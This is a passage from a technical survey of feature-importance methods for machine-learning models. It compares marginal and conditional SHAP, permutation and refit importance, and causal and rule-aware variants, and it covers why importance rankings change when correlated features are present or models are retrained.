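Their example for marginal SHAP is a bank that explains its decisions to loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP, and then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This result follows almost directly from the formula, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The test also assumes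 that applicants can change one feature at a time, but someone who borrows less will usually have smaller monthly repayments too.

One study of conditional SHAP used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. It fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Fitting an elastic net instead can have a similar effect, because it spreads weight over correlated genes and so spreads the marginal SHAP values too.

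Conditional SHAP values depend on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it got a substantial score and the other features' scores fell. Similarly, leaving $X_2$ out of the explanation of $f(x)=x_1$ would raise the conditional score of $X_1$ from 0.55 to 1.

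Some researchers consider this an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", with redlining as the classic case. If a lender's model used neighbourhood but not race, race would have a marginal score of zero but could have a large conditional score. However, comparing the model's predictions between racial groups would also show this influence, without SHAP.

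Marginal SHAP can also give different explanations of models whose predictions are always the same. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same price in two currencies, with $x_1=2x_2$ in every case. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$, and retraining could easily turn one into the other. At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, marginal SHAP gives the two features 20 and 1 for the first model, but 2 and 19 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 10.5 for both models.

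The two formulas give different results only when the prices don't match, which never happens, but marginal SHAP still evaluates the models on such cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is why Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional SHAP for risk management, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal SHAP because the conditional version confuses association with causation.

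### What shuffling does

Permutation importance has the same problem with cases that don't occur. Suppose that the label is exactly $Y=X_1+X_2$, with the same two correlated features, and that the model has learned this rule perfectly. Its squared error is 0. Shuffling replaces $X_1$ with an unrelated value $\tilde X_1$, so

$$\mathrm{PI}_1=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_1-\tilde X_1)^2\bigr]=1+1=2.$$

If one instead removes $X_1$ and trains the model again, the best prediction is $X_2+0.9X_2=1.9X_2$, and

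$$\mathrm{RI}_1=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_1-0.9X_2)^2\bigr]=1-0.9^2=0.19.$$

The scores for $X_2$ are the same by symmetry. Both 2 and 0.19 are correct, but they measure different things. If the features are readings from two sensors, the permutation importance of 2 is the rise in error when one sensor starts to report random readings and the model stays the same. The refit importance of 0.19 is the rise in error when engineers remove that sensor and train a new model, which can get most of the lost information from the other sensor. With independent features, permutation importance would still be 2, but refit importance would be 1.

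Shuffling creates many combinations of feature values that are rare in the original data. The features differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the original cases, but in 29% of cases after shuffling. This does no harm here because the model has learned the exact rule, but a real model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its predictions may have little to do with what it learned. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with sex and pregnancy among its features, where shuffling produces pregnant men.

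In one experiment, researchers trained random forests on 200 cases with two features correlated at 0.9, only one of which affected the label. Where there were training data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the relevant feature. In regions without data, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both. A tree predicts the average label of a group of training cases, and in these regions it may use cases that resemble the new one in the irrelevant feature. Shuffling the irrelevant feature to measure its importance moves many cases into these regions, so the feature seems important.

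In a larger simulation, ten features had known linear effects, and two of them were correlated with each other at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same effect, and often above one with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression kept the right order, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

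But linear models with interactions can extrapolate very badly. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted one to 506 records of house prices in the Boston area. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. The most important feature by permutation was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of 84, so the model predicted the shuffled cases far worse than a constant guess would. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the score fell to about 0.72.

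SHAP gave equally strange results for this model. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (prices are in thousands of dollars), the property tax rate got a SHAP value of 448. One of the filled-in cases behind this score had a predicted price of about −1,000. The random forest's importance scores changed much less, probably because a forest averages training labels and so can't predict a price outside their range.

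### A simulation with mild correlations

Correlations in real data are often much weaker than 0.9. *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino, reports that even mild correlations can spoil a ranking. They simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the label was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few stronger correlations, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data.

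They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, then applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots to each. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. They compared each method's order of the top ten features with the order of the weights that generated the data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

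Across 500 runs, agreement was close to 1 for independent features. For correlated features, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and some runs had negative agreement. Features with one of the three largest true weights often fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino's comparison can't establish their conclusion that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, because it measures the distance between the scores and the process that generated the data. That distance combines errors of the model with errors of the explanation. A model trained on correlated features may rely on them in different proportions from the true weights, and a perfect explanation would then differ from those weights. In linear regression, for example, correlations affect the exact marginal SHAP values only through the fitted weights,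 so if the features vary equally, SHAP can rank them in the wrong order only if the fitted weights already do. The simulation does support the narrower warning that a ranking from a single model can be a poor guide to the process behind the data.

Separating the two errors requires knowing the model's own exact scores. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues derived exact Shapley values for synthetic models in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis* and compared explanations with those values. Correlated features and nonlinear interactions both made the explanations less accurate, and the interactions seemed to have the larger effect.

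### Shuffling only what the other features can't predict

Conditional permutation keeps the shuffled cases realistic. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) analyses a version that first trains a small model to predict the feature from all the others. The method then calculates each case's residual (the feature's actual value minus its predicted value), shuffles the residuals among the cases, adds them back to the predictions, and measures how much the main model's error rises.

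For $Y=X_1+X_2$, conditional permutation replaces $X_1$ with $0.9X_2$ plus a residual from another case, which gives an importance of $2\times0.19=0.38$, twice the refit importance. A refitted model in effect sets the missing residual to its average of 0, which adds 0.19 to the error. Conditional permutation inserts a wrong residual, which adds another 0.19. One can recover the refit value by averaging the model's predictions over $n$ replacement values before computing the error, then dividing the score by $1+1/n$.

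Despite their similar names, conditional permutation and conditional SHAP treat features the model doesn't use differently. In the model $f(x)=x_1$, conditional permutation gives $X_2$ a score of 0 because replacing its value never changes the prediction.

The method needs one extra model per feature, but these models can often be simple and don't need labels. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the score of a feature that adds nothing approaches zero if either the main model ignores the feature or the replacement values have the right distribution. Refit importance compares two separately trained models, so errors in either can distort it. With a linear model and normally distributed features, ten times as much training data reduces the bias in the method's score for a feature that adds nothing about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for refit importance.

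The replacement values can still be unrealistic, because adding another case's residual assumes that residuals are spread the same way everywhere. Borgonovo and colleagues show that with two strongly correlated features limited to values between 0 and 1, some of the new values fall outside these limits. They therefore convert every feature to a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals, and convert the results back. This method is exact if the converted features are jointly normal.

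The housing data show how much scores can depend on that assumption. The score for large lots fell from 220 to 0.72 with this method, but only to 54 with another method that relies on the same assumption and draws replacements differently. The two methods should agree if the assumption holds and the estimates are good, so at least one of those conditions probably fails here.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

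Conditional and refit importance can make every feature in a useful set look dispensable. In the example with $Y=X_1+X_2$, adding either feature to a model that already has the other lowers the error by only 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8, the full variance of the label.

| Score for $Y=X_1+X_2$ | Each feature alone | Both as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 7.6 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 7.6 |
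| Refit | 0.19 | 3.8 |

One gets a group score by shuffling both columns together, so that each value of $X_1$ stays with its paired value, or by removing both columns and retraining. One can't calculate the group score by adding the individual scores. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable check for hidden shared importance is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. The computation grows quickly with the number of features, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs.

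Grouping also removes the difference between the marginal and conditional SHAP scores for $f(x)=x_1$. If SHAP treats the two features as one player, that player gets the full score of 1 in both versions, because no feature outside the group is correlated with those in it. If $X_1$ were also correlated with some $X_3$ in another group, the two versions could give different scores again.

A group score doesn't show which of two correlated debt measures a bank's model uses. Someone also has to choose the groups. Cickovic and Serafino recommend groups with a clear meaning, such as credit behaviour or demographics, but warn that defining them can become a research task in itself when many features are correlated.

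### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP needs the model's expected prediction for every subset of known features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 14 features have 16,384 subsets. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe two ways to estimate these expected predictions. The first estimates the distribution of the missing features, draws values from it and averages the model's predictions. The second trains a new model to predict the original model's output from the known features alone.

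Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. On a dataset about the age of shellfish with eight features, it took about 4 minutes, versus about 12 hours for the previous best method, and was 3.3% more accurate. On census data with 14 features, it took 3 days instead of 35 to explain predictions for 162 people, which is still slow, and it was slightly less accurate. The older methods ran on different hardware, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

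The shellfish measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, and ignoring it made the estimates much worse. Treating the features as independent scored 9.1 and TabPFN scored 1.1 on a measure of how far the estimated subset predictions are from the model's full predictions (lower is better). For the census data, where the numerical features are almost uncorrelated, the scores were 0.041 and about 0.03.

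Sparse data can cause errors in the opposite direction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model is $10x_2$, the two features are independent, and one of 100 cases has an unusually high $x_1=5$, together with $x_2=1$. An analyst who estimates the expected prediction given $x_1=5$ from matching cases finds only this one and gets 10, although the correct value is 0. As a result, $x_1$ receives about half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Assuming a simple distribution for the features avoids this problem, but if the real distribution is different, the scores will be wrong no matter how much data one collects.

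### Confidence intervals and tests

Recent work has added statistical inference to conditional scores. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package, computes conditional importance with a choice of methods for drawing replacement values. In its example, two features have a correlation of 0.8 but only one affects the label, and conditional importance correctly shows that the other adds nothing. The package can also report how much the scores vary across repeated data splits and model refits, but this range isn't a confidence interval with a known error rate.

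Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives such intervals for a global version of conditional SHAP that divides the variance of the model's predictions among the features. For $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ with correlation 0.9, this version would give each feature 1.9, half of the total variance. Whitehouse and colleagues' intervals were for marginal SHAP.

Gnasso compared conditional and marginal importance on the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_3$, where the unused feature $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The exact conditional importance of $X_2$ is 1.28, and its marginal importance is 0. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the conditional interval for $X_2$ excluded zero every time, while the marginal interval did so in 5%. A significant conditional score therefore doesn't show that the model uses a feature. When Gnasso applied the method to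 concrete strength and Californian house prices, all eight features were significant in both cases.

The intervals become too narrow when features are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, 95% intervals for one feature of the pair contained the true value only 78% of the time. At 0.9, they did so 73% of the time for one feature and 68% for the other, and more data don't fix this. Gnasso recommends giving features with correlations of about 0.9 or more a group score, or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

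Reyero Lobo and colleagues test whether a feature improves the prediction of the label once the model has the other features. A feature that only cancels noise in another can pass, because it does improve the prediction. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when the true importance is zero, so the researchers use a Wilcoxon test to compare each case's error before and after conditional permutation. This test uses only the signs and ranks of the differences. Its false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the distance between the estimated and true distributions of the replacement values.

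In an experiment on breast-cancer data, researchers added an irrelevant feature and varied its correlation with the real ones. The test detected real features while keeping false alarms under control. A more cautious method, which widens the intervals, detected none of them.

### Using the causes of the correlation

Marginal and conditional SHAP don't account for why features are correlated. Causal versions of SHAP calculate the model's average prediction when the known features are set to their values, including any effect this has on the other features. For $f(x)=x_1$, the scores depend on which feature causes the other. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, setting $X_2$ to 1 raises the average of $X_1$ to 0.9, so $X_1$ scores 0.55 and $X_2$ scores 0.45. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, setting $X_2$ doesn't change $X_1$, so $X_1$ scores 1 and $X_2$ scores 0. The scores are the same if a third variable causes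 both, as in an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023).

Most earlier causal methods require an expert to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the graph from the data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent given some of the others. It then determines the direction of the remaining links where it can, and estimates the strength of each effect by regression. When it computes SHAP values, it samples each missing feature from that feature's estimated relationship with its causes. Finally, it multiplies each feature's score by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

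Data alone often can't determine the causal directions. In the example, $X_2$ causing $X_1$ and $X_1$ causing $X_2$ produce the same correlation, so choosing between a credit of 0.45 and 0 for $X_2$ requires outside knowledge. A hidden common cause can also lead to errors in the search for causal links.

The weighting also gives a score of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily, so the method could hide the kind of misplaced reliance that an auditor is looking for. Rescaling can reverse the signs of the scores. Suppose two features contribute +3 and −2 to a prediction, for a total of 1, and have causal shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted contributions are 0.9 and −1.4, which add up to −0.5. To restore the total of 1, the method multiplies both by −2, and the scores become −1.8 and +2.8.

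### Respecting known relations between features

Some features depend on others by an exact rule, which is easier to establish than a cause. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a table of loan applicants with columns for age and life stage (young, middle or older). Ordinary SHAP can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". For one rejected applicant, it ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a score of +0.23.

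RelShap collects such rules from the database structure, the query that produced the table and the data themselves, and users can review the rules. When the SHAP calculation fixes some features, RelShap fills in any others that the rules determine and draws only the rest from the background data. An age of 35 then always comes with the life stage "middle". For the rejected applicant, the score for life stage fell to zero and age became the most important feature.

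In a controlled test, the model's predictions depended only on age for all possible applicants but changed with life stage for impossible ones. Ordinary SHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the feature subsets it evaluated, conditional SHAP in 4.8% and RelShap in none. Only RelShap always ranked age first. Lee and colleagues deliberately made the model depend on life stage for impossible applicants, so the test shows that such cases can distort SHAP but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. On real datasets, RelShap usually changed the rankings, but nobody knows which rankings are correct.

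RelShap, like conditional SHAP, can give credit to features the model doesn't use. If a model used only life stage, knowing the age would determine the prediction just as well, so each feature would get half the credit.

RelShap adds little computing time. Finding the rules took less than 12 seconds for seven of the nine datasets and about eight minutes for the slowest. The rules also make some feature subsets equivalent, so RelShap can reuse results and often runs faster than ordinary SHAP. But rules found in a small dataset may not hold in general, and RelShap treats every accepted rule as true. It also doesn't account for ordinary correlations. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 follow no exact rule, so by default RelShap draws them independently, as marginal SHAP does.

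## Why rankings change when the model is retrained

Training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different importance rankings. Most training programs make random choices, such as which rows to use for each tree. When features are correlated, those choices can determine which of them the model relies on. This adds to the problem of dividing credit among correlated features within one fixed model, because retraining changes the model itself.

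### Equally accurate models

In the earlier example, the label is $Y=X_1+X_2$, and the features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A model $wx_1+(2-w)x_2$ has a mean squared error of $0.2(w-1)^2$, while the label's variance is 3.8. The models $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ therefore both explain 98.7% of the variance. The average absolute SHAP values are 1.20 for $X_1$ and 0.40 for $X_2$ in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

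A model that ignores $X_1$ and predicts $2x_2$ still explains 94.7% of the variance. If the correlation were 0.5, the same model would leave a third of the variance unexplained, so comparing accuracy would rule out far more of these models.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a chosen kind that predict about equally well. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, define it as

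$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(Y,f(X))]\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of models and $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable error. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident.

For small models, researchers can list much of the set of models that fit the data about equally well. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) did this for regressions that use only a few features. In its simulated data, the models often used feature 599 instead of feature 600, the one that truly affected the outcome, and the two had similar importance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was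 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for the "bank" dataset. When the ranking came from the best 100 trees instead of one, agreement with the best 10,000 rose to 0.89 and 0.64.

### Faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of interchangeable features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it orders every pair without ties.

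To prove this, suppose that feature $j$ scores higher than feature $k$ in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. That order contradicts the scores in one of the models, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

The theorem assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, without any further axioms. They concede it is obvious that a fixed ranking can't agree with models that contradict each other, so the practical question is when retrained models contradict each other.

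Random training is equally likely to rank either of two features, $j$ and $k$, above the other if swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged and the training method has no built-in preference between them. This is because every model that ranks $j$ higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks $k$ higher, and training is as likely to produce one as the other.

Correlation makes the ranking of two features unstable only when they are also about equally important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours and calculated how often the models ranked a pair of features in different orders. This flip rate can be at most about 50%. It was 48% for two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, but 2% for another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance. In data on 32,581 loans, no correlated pair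 was unstable, even one with a correlation of 0.86.

Turning off all random sampling made XGBoost produce the same ranking with every seed (the starting number for its random choices), but the ranking still isn't reliable, because it also depends on which rows the model is trained on. When the group kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features had unstable orders, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's own sampling varied.

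### How boosting concentrates credit

Boosted trees are prone to such reversals because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Once the first tree has used $X_1$, the only new information in $X_2$ is the part that $X_1$ can't predict, which has variance $1-\rho^2$ at a correlation of $\rho$. Caraker and colleagues derive how often $T$ trees split on each feature:

$$n_{\text{first}}=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_{\text{other}}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad \frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

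If two equally useful features have a correlation of 0.7, the one chosen first would get about twice as many splits as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, it would get 5.3 times as many, which with 100 trees is 84 splits to 16.

This result depends on assumptions that the impossibility theorem does not. The Lean version of the ratio uses nine axioms, including the split counts and the assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. The full set of results, which includes how averaged scores converge, uses sixteen.

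Measured ratios of splits depart a long way from the formula at high correlations:

| Depth of the trees | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

The formula gives a reason to expect uneven credit, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate how uneven the credit will be. It assumes that one tree extracts all of a feature's information, but a tree of depth 1 makes a single cut, which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.6\rho^2$ fits these trees fairly well, but no such correction fits trees of depth 10, whose ratio is above 2 even at a correlation of 0.3. Importance also isn't strictly proportional to the number of splits. On the tumour data, the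 importance per split typically varied by 35% for trees of depth 1 and 66% for trees of depth 6.

The same three researchers tested the mechanism in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), using simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing. When they instead averaged the scores of separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

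Across 50 repetitions, rankings from a single model with about 15,000 trees had an average rank correlation of 0.938, while rankings averaged over separate models had 0.977. Correlated features don't explain all of this gap, because the single model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.973), and its predictions were worse.

Other kinds of model divide credit differently. For $Y=X_1+X_2$ and unlimited data, lasso regression gives both features the same weight at any correlation below 1, unless the penalty is so large that it drops both. It gives one feature more weight than the other when data are limited and the features are nearly duplicates. Caraker and colleagues therefore make too strong an assumption when they treat the lasso as keeping exactly one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ratio infinite at any correlation.

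A random forest trains its trees separately, so no tree's choices depend on another's, and the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. But two features with almost equal scores can still swap places. Caraker and colleagues didn't test the lasso and forest results experimentally, but they tested neural networks on the tumour data. In those tests, 87% of all pairs had flip rates above 10%, compared with 37% for XGBoost.

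Random sampling in SHAP explains little of that figure. When the group kept one network fixed and only redrew the background data, 11% of pairs were unstable. But the sampling can change rankings for individual predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reran the same estimator on the same model and case and found that even the top-ranked feature could change.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 and a flip rate above 10%, meaning that three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93%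 among those with 20 or more. On eight of the datasets, the share ranged from 50% to 75% depending on the number, depth and learning rate of the trees.

With only twenty models, a pair with a true rate of 10% crosses the threshold 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% does so 60% of the time. The researchers therefore call 68% a lower bound and suggest the true figure is 75% to 85%.

However, the test can also overstate instability. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. A single flip between two unimportant features is also enough to make a dataset count as unstable. The survey shows that some instability is common, but not that the top of the ranking usually changes.

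In some applications, even the top feature can change when the model is retrained. The group simulated a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for its decision and whose model uses five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Simulations in the paper's appendices suggest that rare outcomes and missing data make rankings less stable. Of 20 correlated pairs, 7 were unstable when there were equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 19 when there were three negatives for every positive, and all 20 when there were five or more. In a separate simulation with a correlation of 0.9, making 10% of the data missing at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

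The result for rare outcomes also matters when records miss positive cases and count them as negatives. If half of all cases are positive but only a third of those are recorded as positive, the data contain five recorded negatives for every recorded positive. Incomplete records could therefore make a ranking less stable as well as biased.

### Averaging scores and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models with different seeds, averaging each feature's scores and testing the difference between each pair of correlated features. For $M$ models, the test statistic is

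$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar d_{jk}|}{s_{jk}/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar d_{jk}$ is the average difference between the two features' scores and $s_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. They suggest starting with 5 models and using at least 25 if any pair is in doubt. Reporting ties gives up completeness in exchange for stability.

The earlier landslide map can serve as an example. There, only slope affected landslides, but people recorded all those near roads and a quarter of those elsewhere. Suppose that the data now describe slope by two correlated features, slope angle and ruggedness, and that five retrained models give these global SHAP scores (invented, but close to those in the earlier example):

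| Model | Slope angle | Ruggedness | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.109 |
| Average | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.112 |

Slope angle beats ruggedness in three models and loses in two. The average difference is 0.005 and its standard deviation is 0.047, so

$$Z=\frac{0.005}{0.047/\sqrt5}=0.24,$$

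and the two features tie. The road differs from slope angle by 0.047 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026, which gives $Z=4.1$. Its difference from ruggedness gives $Z=5.3$. With only five models, a cutoff of 2.78 from the t-distribution is safer than 1.96, but the conclusions are the same.

The road therefore ranks first, with slope angle and ruggedness tied behind it. Caraker and colleagues also advise reporting a total for each correlated group, which matters here because the two slope features together score about 0.125, slightly more than the road.

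If a pair of features passes the test, the order of their averages is reliable, but single models may still disagree. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, a single model reverses the order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average of $M$ models reverses it with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. Caraker and colleagues state that pairs with $Z$ above 1.96 have flip rates of about 2.5% at most, but this is true only of the averages. With 25 models and a $Z$ of 1.96, their formula gives a flip rate of 35% for single models.

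Some pairs need many models. For the two measures of tumour size, the average scores were 0.940 and 0.901, and $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15. Bringing the chance of a reversal down to 5% takes

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx120.$$

The group reports no reversals among averages of 50 models, but it trained only 50 models, so it probably had only one such average. A new set of 50 would reverse the order about 14% of the time, according to the formula. Reporting a tie is more sensible than training hundreds of models to determine which of two measures of the same tumour ranks higher.

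### What to average

Analysts can average the models' scores, or average their predictions and score the combined model. Because SHAP is linear, both methods give the same SHAP values for individual predictions, but their global scores differ. If a feature adds 0.1 to a prediction in half the models and subtracts 0.1 in the other half, averaging the absolute values gives 0.1, while averaging the signed values before taking the absolute value gives 0. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute values. *First-Mover Bias* averages signed values, which removes chance effects better.

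*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues for averaging the models' predictions instead of their importance scores when the scores are based on prediction error. Averaging scores reduces their random variation but keeps the bias caused by each model's error. In the example with $Y=X_1+X_2$, the true refit importance of $X_1$ is 0.19. The model $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ has an error of 0.05, so comparing it with the best model without $X_1$ gives a score of only $0.19-0.05=0.14$. The mirror-image model, $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, also scores 0.14, so the average score is still 0.14. Averaging the two models' predictions gives exactly $x_1+x_2$, which has no error and gives the correct score of 0.19.

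Caraker and colleagues say their results challenge this advice, because a single ensemble gave less stable SHAP rankings than separate models did. But the ensemble they tested was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Paillard and colleagues mean an average over separately trained models, which don't depend on one another in this way.

Neither kind of averaging removes the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. In a simulation that combined seven datasets with seven training seeds, averaging over models cut the variation due to seeds by 86% but cut the variation due to the data by only 31%.

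The confidence intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues cover sampling uncertainty, but they are guaranteed only if the combinations of feature values that SHAP creates aren't too rare in the real data. For two normally distributed features, this condition holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply to many of the pairs whose order is in doubt.

### Stable scores from wrong labels

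The road in the landslide example had the most consistent score, although roads have no effect on landslides there. All five models learned the same false pattern because they used the same incomplete records.

The earlier decomposition of label errors shows why more models wouldn't help. The probability of a positive label was $m=aq+b$, where $q$ is the true probability and $b$ the part that doesn't follow it. By linearity, the average SHAP value over $M$ models is

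$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\phi_j(f_i)=a\,\phi_j(q)+\phi_j(b)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\phi_j(f_i-m).$$

Averaging shrinks only the last term, which contains the models' individual errors. The label error $\phi_j(b)$ is the same in every model, so averaging does not reduce it.

Searching the whole Rashomon set doesn't solve this either, because the set consists of models that predict the recorded labels well. On the landslide records, the best possible model has a squared error of 0.118. A model that gives the true probability of a landslide everywhere has an error of 0.155, or 31% more, so an analyst who accepts only models within a few percent of the best would reject it and keep only models that use the road.

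Donnelly and colleagues address a similar problem caused by unmeasured features. In loan default data, one feature was clearly important when it was the only one in the models, but its range of possible scores included zero once they added other features. Their method widens the Rashomon set to allow for unmeasured features and reports the range of scores across it. The analyst has to supply a limit on how much those features could matter, because it can't be estimated from the data.

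Measures of an explanation's reliability that rely on stability have the same limitation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the index

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the average distance between explanations before and after a small change, such as retraining with a new seed. A value near 1 means that the explanation barely changes. An explanation that gives every feature the same score for every model would get a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as an addition to checks of correctness and causal analysis, not a replacement for them.

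The index can also hide changes in rank. Slope angle and ruggedness swap places between models 1 and 2 in the table, but the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores is only 0.075, which gives an index of 0.93. Expressing the probabilities in percent raises the distance to 7.5 and lowers the index to 0.12.

*First-Mover Bias* instead divides the variation of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's importance. It calls features with high importance and low relative variation "robust drivers" that are "genuinely important". A simplified version using the global scores in the table gives a relative variation of 36% for slope angle and 2% for the road, so the road would count as a robust driver.

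## Features that matter only by compensating for others

A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can still make a model more accurate by cancelling noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. If the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. Sex then gets a high importance score, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

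### Noise and a copy of the noise

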